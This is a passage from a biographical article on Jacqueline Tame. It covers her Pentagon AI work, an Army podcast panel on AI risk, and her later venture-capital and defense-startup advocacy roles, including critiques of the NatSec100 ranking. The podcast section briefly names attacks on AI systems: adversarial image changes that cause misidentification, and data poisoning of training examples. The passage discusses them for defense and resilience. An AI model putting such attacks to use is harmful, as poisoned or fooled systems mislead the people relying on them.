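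Groen made a similar argument in April, telling Defense News that AI's productivity gains were becoming "an economic necessity" as budgets tightened. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that he had earlier warned the military not to focus so much on AI for finding targets that it neglected other uses.

The interview article also describes a project with the Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment. Helicopter maintenance records contain codes for the part of the aircraft that needed work, and many of the codes were wrong. The JAIC's software had corrected more than 400,000 old entries and suggested the right code for new ones. Accurate records should eventually make it possible to predict failures. The article gives no figure for how many helicopters were ready to fly, which the regiment would presumably care about more than the number of corrections.

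Tame added that it was "not easy" to bring AI to the tactical edge (units in the field). The center first had to clean the data and remove technical, policy and sometimes cultural barriers. She described the Joint Common Foundation as a "fabric" that would connect the smaller platforms the services already had.

### Testing and AI risk

Tame's clearest public statement about AI reliability in this period concerned test and evaluation, DoD's process for checking that equipment works before relying on it. She told Federal News Network that testing AI required "an entirely different framework" from testing other technologies. The JAIC was developing such a framework with DoD's testing leadership, and the work had exposed gaps in how the department bought data labeling and evaluation services.

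The interview does not include her reasons, but the general argument is well known. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so testers can check it against a specification. A machine learning system learns its behavior from examples, and it may do well in tests and then fail when field conditions differ from those examples. Retraining can also change its behavior. Testers therefore have to examine the data as well as the software, and repeat the tests after the system is in use.

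The center also tried to make testing easier to buy. In February 2021, Jane Pinelis, its head of AI testing and evaluation, described a planned contract with several companies that any DoD office working on AI could use, and said she hoped to award it that month (Edwards, 2021). The center had a purchasing agreement for testing services by February 2022, when the company Technica announced that it had a spot on it (Lyons-Burt, 2022). If this was the same contract, it came about a year late.

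Beyond testing, Tame said little about AI safety in the two press articles. Her warning that AI was not a panacea was about old systems that could not exchange data, not about AI behaving dangerously. Neither article quotes her on accidents, the loss of human control or autonomous weapons, although the Federal News Network reporter mentioned that the JAIC was also working on weapons that could detect enemies without human help.

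The Army podcast discussed risk in more depth. Tame appeared on it with Pinelis and Alka Patel, the center's head of AI ethics policy. The episode lasts almost 56 minutes, but the published notes list only the main points without attributing them to individual speakers, so they can be credited only to the panel as a whole.

Researchers had shown that small changes to an image could make AI software misidentify it, for instance by mistaking a panda for a toaster. The panel considered this kind of attack a niche problem that was drawing research money away from easier and more damaging ones. It named data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from, and weaknesses in patching, presumably meaning software without up-to-date security fixes. The panel wanted DoD to concentrate on making its AI systems resilient. Putting the simpler attacks first is sensible if they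 are more likely, but the notes contain no evidence on how common either kind was.

The panel also asked how DoD could ensure that "moral agents" used its AI tools, and expected the choice of human operators to become more important. The notes do not explain how DoD should choose or train these operators.

According to The Convergence, the panel also distinguished between using AI for repetitive work, which was already possible, and using it on the battlefield, which would require better data, modern IT, skilled staff, new policies and more willingness to accept risk. The notes also suggest that AI could prompt the first major reorganization of DoD since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. The House Intelligence Committee had modeled its DIA reforms on the same law, so the comparison may well have come from Tame, but either of the other guests could have made it.

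## Technology companies, venture capital and the Silicon Valley Defense Group, since 2021

Since leaving DoD in the spring of 2021, Tame has mostly worked for companies and investors that want government money or business. She has also run a nonprofit that promotes defense startups. Only her appointments at the AI company Clarifai and the nonprofit have exact dates. The order of the others comes from her biographies.

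### From Clarifai to PsiQuantum

Clarifai announced Tame as a senior advisor and member of its Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 May 2021. The company had just over 100 employees and made software that recognizes objects in images and video and analyzes text and speech. Its customers included defense and intelligence agencies. Two retired generals had joined the council earlier that year, including Robert Ashley, who had directed DIA during most of the House committee's review.

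Tame was also a founding partner of Title 60 Strategies, which advised clients on defense and intelligence policy, emerging technology and dealing with Congress. Her Common Mission Project biography lists the firm and gives the JAIC as her most recent job, so the firm probably dates from 2021. Its name is presumably a play on Titles 10 and 50 of the US Code, which cover the armed forces and most intelligence activities.

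Tame next became vice president for innovation at Landus, a farmer-owned cooperative in Iowa that handles grain, feed and agricultural services. It was an unusual job for a defense official. Landus had about 600 full-time employees, according to Iowa Farm Bureau's *Landus sponsors 'moonshot' ag ideas* (2021), and had just opened an Innovation Center to connect its farmers with developers of early-stage technology. Tame's title suggests that she worked on this, but her biographies do not describe the job, and Playground's does not mention it.

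By 2022 Tame was PsiQuantum's first director of government affairs, according to the Chamber of Commerce page. The company is trying to build a large quantum computer, which would store information in quantum states and could in principle solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. These states are fragile, so a useful machine has to correct errors as it runs. Building one takes years and a great deal of money before there is anything to sell, so governments are important as funders and early customers.

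PsiQuantum's later efforts to win federal support illustrate the purpose of such a job. In 2025 its chief scientific officer, Pete Shadbolt, asked Congress to support a quantum computer dedicated to US government research, the American Institute of Physics reported. In 2026, after Tame had left, PsiQuantum announced a proposed $100 million incentive under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing. The company said the incentive built on "years of collaboration across the U.S. government", which may include work she did.

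### Playground and non-dilutive funding

Some time before February 2024, Tame moved from PsiQuantum to one of its investors, Playground Global, as operating partner for external affairs. Playground is a venture capital firm that invests in young companies working on difficult science and engineering. An operating partner usually advises a firm's companies rather than choosing its investments. Playground's biography of Tame, still online in July 2026, lists government policy, regulation, dual-use markets and "non-dilutive funding" among her subjects. She does not seem to have announced a newer post.

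Non-dilutive funding is money that a company receives without giving up shares, often through a government grant or contract. If a startup worth $20 million raises $5 million for a prototype by selling new shares, the investor owns a fifth of the resulting $25 million company. If an agency pays the $5 million under a research contract instead, the existing owners keep the whole company, though it has to do the work the agency wants. Earlier investors benefit too, which is why a venture firm would pay someone to look for such money.

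Some government funding is dilutive. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about a tenth in Intel in return for funds that included CHIPS Act grants. Whether PsiQuantum's proposed incentive is non-dilutive depends on its terms.

The job also involves helping companies with dual-use technology find government buyers. A company that makes sensors for factories may have no idea which DoD office could use them. In a guide for startups, the venture firm a16z compares finding out who makes the department's buying decisions to "navigating a maze in the dark". An adviser can look for an office that has a budget and a problem the technology could solve, then work out which kind of contract would be quickest. Companies also benefit from knowing the security and export rules before they design a product, because later changes are expensive.

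Timing is also a problem for startups, because DoD plans its spending well ahead and Congress has to approve it. A startup can win a small research award and run out of cash before anyone can place a large order. Matthew Steckman, president of the defense company Anduril, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that companies like his had to "leap across those small pools of funding into mainline budgets". Tame had worked on both sides of this process, in Congress and in DoD, and Playground presumably hired her largely for that experience.

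### The Silicon Valley Defense Group

The Silicon Valley Defense Group (SVDG) tries to bring startups, investors and defense officials together. In the group's *The NatSec100* (2025), co-founder James Cross said it began in 2015 and had a "mandate" from Senator John McCain, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. OODA Loop's *The Silicon Valley Defense Group NatSec 100* mentions only a meeting with McCain, so the mandate was probably informal. The group itself was informal until it became a registered nonprofit in 2020.

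The Silicon Valley Defense Group's stated aim is to connect "the people, capital, and ideas" that will give allied democracies a lasting advantage in security technology, according to its *Annual Report* (2023). It holds dinners and webinars, publishes research and writes to policymakers. More than 60 technology companies and investors signed its letter asking Congress to maintain support in the fiscal 2024 National Defense Authorization Act for the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The group also joined two other alliances and 44 companies in urging the Biden administration to buy existing commercial software instead of paying to build new systems from scratch.

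Tame became acting executive director of SVDG in early 2024, succeeding Sam Gray, its first executive director. She had worked with the group for some time and had recently joined its executive board. Playground Global's *Silicon Valley Defense Group Announces Jacqueline Tame as Acting Executive Director* (2024) is dated 6 February, though SVDG later said she had been acting director since January. She kept her job at Playground.

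She said she wanted SVDG to be "truly strategic and ruthlessly focused" on work it was unusually well placed to do, but she named no programs or targets. More specific projects followed. Silicon Valley Defense Group's *Initiatives* lists a new Industry Council, whose private-sector members advise the group, and an Industry Collaboration Toolkit. The toolkit helps startups negotiate partnerships with "primes", the large contractors that deal directly with DoD, so that a startup can supply part of a bigger program without winning its own DoD contract.

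Mike Keating, a former naval officer who had run the public-sector business of Deep Labs AI, succeeded Tame as executive director between December 2024 and 9 July 2025. Silicon Valley Defense Group's announcement is undated, but a biography that Canada's CDA Institute filed in December 2024 still listed Tame as acting director, and Silicon Valley Defense Group (2025) quoted Keating as director on 9 July 2025. Tame was still on the executive board when he took over.

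### The 2024 NatSec100

SVDG's best-known publication is the NatSec100, an annual ranking of 100 venture-backed defense and dual-use startups. The group launched it in 2023 under Gray and published the second edition on 11 July 2024, while Tame was in charge. JPMorganChase sponsored it.

SVDG devised the formula with two investment firms, Franklin Templeton and Balyasny Asset Management. For the first edition, as Silicon Valley Defense Group (2023) explained, eligible companies worked in at least one of the 14 technology areas that DoD considers critical. Each received a weighted score based on:

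- growth in its number of employees;
- the total capital it had raised;
- its recent momentum in raising money.

The 2024 edition's criteria also included headcount growth and total capital. These criteria mostly measure investor confidence, so a company could rank highly with a product that DoD had never bought or that did not work well in the field. SVDG acknowledged in 2025 that the list did not directly measure "operational impact", which it blamed on a lack of consistent public contracting data.

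The main finding in 2024 was a gap between private investment and government business. The 100 companies had raised $53 billion since their founding, $11 billion of it in the previous 12 months, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Wins Few Government Contracts* (2024). They had earned $22 billion from federal awards, only $6 billion of it from DoD. The Silicon Valley Defense Group said in *SVDG’s NATSEC100, sponsored by JPMorganChase* (2024) that several trends were improving but the overall picture was "still far from rosy".

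Cambium (2024), a materials company on the list, said the total raised rose 20%, from $42 billion to more than $52 billion, but those amounts give an increase of about 24%. The two editions also covered different sets of companies, so part of any change may come from changes in the list.

The gap between the money these companies have raised and their sales is real, but the ranking exaggerates its significance. SVDG selects companies partly because they have raised a lot of money, so their funding will look large beside their sales. Many also raised the money for commercial products. SpaceX alone has attracted tens of billions of dollars in private funding and government awards, and from 2025 SVDG presented many of its figures with and without SpaceX.

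The companies' share of DoD's spending is a better measure, and it has stayed very small. Defense Daily's *DoD Spending On Startups Doubles But Remains Scant Overall, SVDG Report Says* reported that, excluding SpaceX, DoD spent nearly $2 billion in 2024 on the companies in the 2025 edition, up from $856.3 million a year earlier. Even with SpaceX included, the total was under half a percent of the department's budget. After the 2026 edition, Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) quoted an analysis that put the listed companies' share of DoD contract obligations (money legally committed) at 0.5%.

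### Policy as code

Tame's most distinctive public argument in these years is that government should treat policy as code. She discussed the idea in *Policy as Code*, a podcast interview released by the software company Second Front on 7 May 2024, and argued for it in *Cracking the Code of Policy*, an undated podcast episode from Common Mission Project. According to that episode's summary, she wanted officials to be able to simulate the wider effects of a policy change.

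Suppose DoD requires a lawyer to review every purchase above $1 million and is considering lowering the limit to $500,000. If software could process both the rule and the purchasing records, an official could apply the new limit to last year's purchases and see how many extra reviews each office would face. The software could also find other directives that still used the old limit. This goes beyond the decision aid Tame had wanted from GAMECHANGER, which was meant to apply existing rules to a particular case.

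No critic seems to have responded directly to Tame's version, but similar work elsewhere suggests where it would succeed. France's OpenFisca software simulates changes to taxes and benefits, where much of the law is arithmetic. Many military rules are not arithmetic. The laws of war, for example, prohibit attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and nobody can turn that into a formula without first making a legal judgment. People also respond to new rules. In the purchasing example, offices might split their orders to stay under the limit, which a simulation based on last year's records would miss. The idea is therefore most promising for DoD's many routine administrative rules.

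### Buying from startups, and the critics

On the Second Front podcast, Tame also discussed the role of venture capital in national security and how non-dilutive funding and regulatory strategy could help companies get new technology into government use. She returned to the subject on 11 July 2024, when she moderated the panel that launched the NatSec100. Silicon Valley Defense Group's *Webinar* (2024) lists the speakers as Ellen Lord, a former DoD acquisition chief; George Hoyem of In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies; Ruth Ann Clark of JPMorganChase; and Tyler Sweatt, Second Front's chief executive.

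Nearly everyone involved stood to gain if DoD bought more from startups. Tame worked for a venture firm while she ran SVDG. Sweatt, who had interviewed her on a podcast, led Second Front, which announced that it had been named to the NatSec100. JPMorganChase, which serves defense companies, paid for the ranking. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but SVDG advocated for the companies it ranked, and its reports should be read as advocacy.

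Among the industry's critics, Roberto González warned in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* that startups, large technology companies and their investors were profiting from a push toward costly high-tech systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) similarly argued that Silicon Valley had remade defense contracting and opened DoD's "checkbook" wide.

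That seems inconsistent with a share of 0.5% because the two sources cover different companies. The Bulletin's article covers giants such as Google and Microsoft, while the NatSec100 excludes publicly traded companies. A startup that goes public therefore drops off the list, as a dozen had by 2026, and its contracts no longer count toward the total. The small share shows that private startups still sell little to DoD, but it doesn't measure sales by the technology industry as a whole.

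The NatSec100 also does not show how much DoD should buy from startups. Much of the department's contract spending goes on things like warships, fuel and maintenance, for which few startups compete. A fairer test would compare startups with established contractors on price, performance and market share in markets where both have a suitable product, such as small drones or software, but the NatSec100 was not designed to do this.
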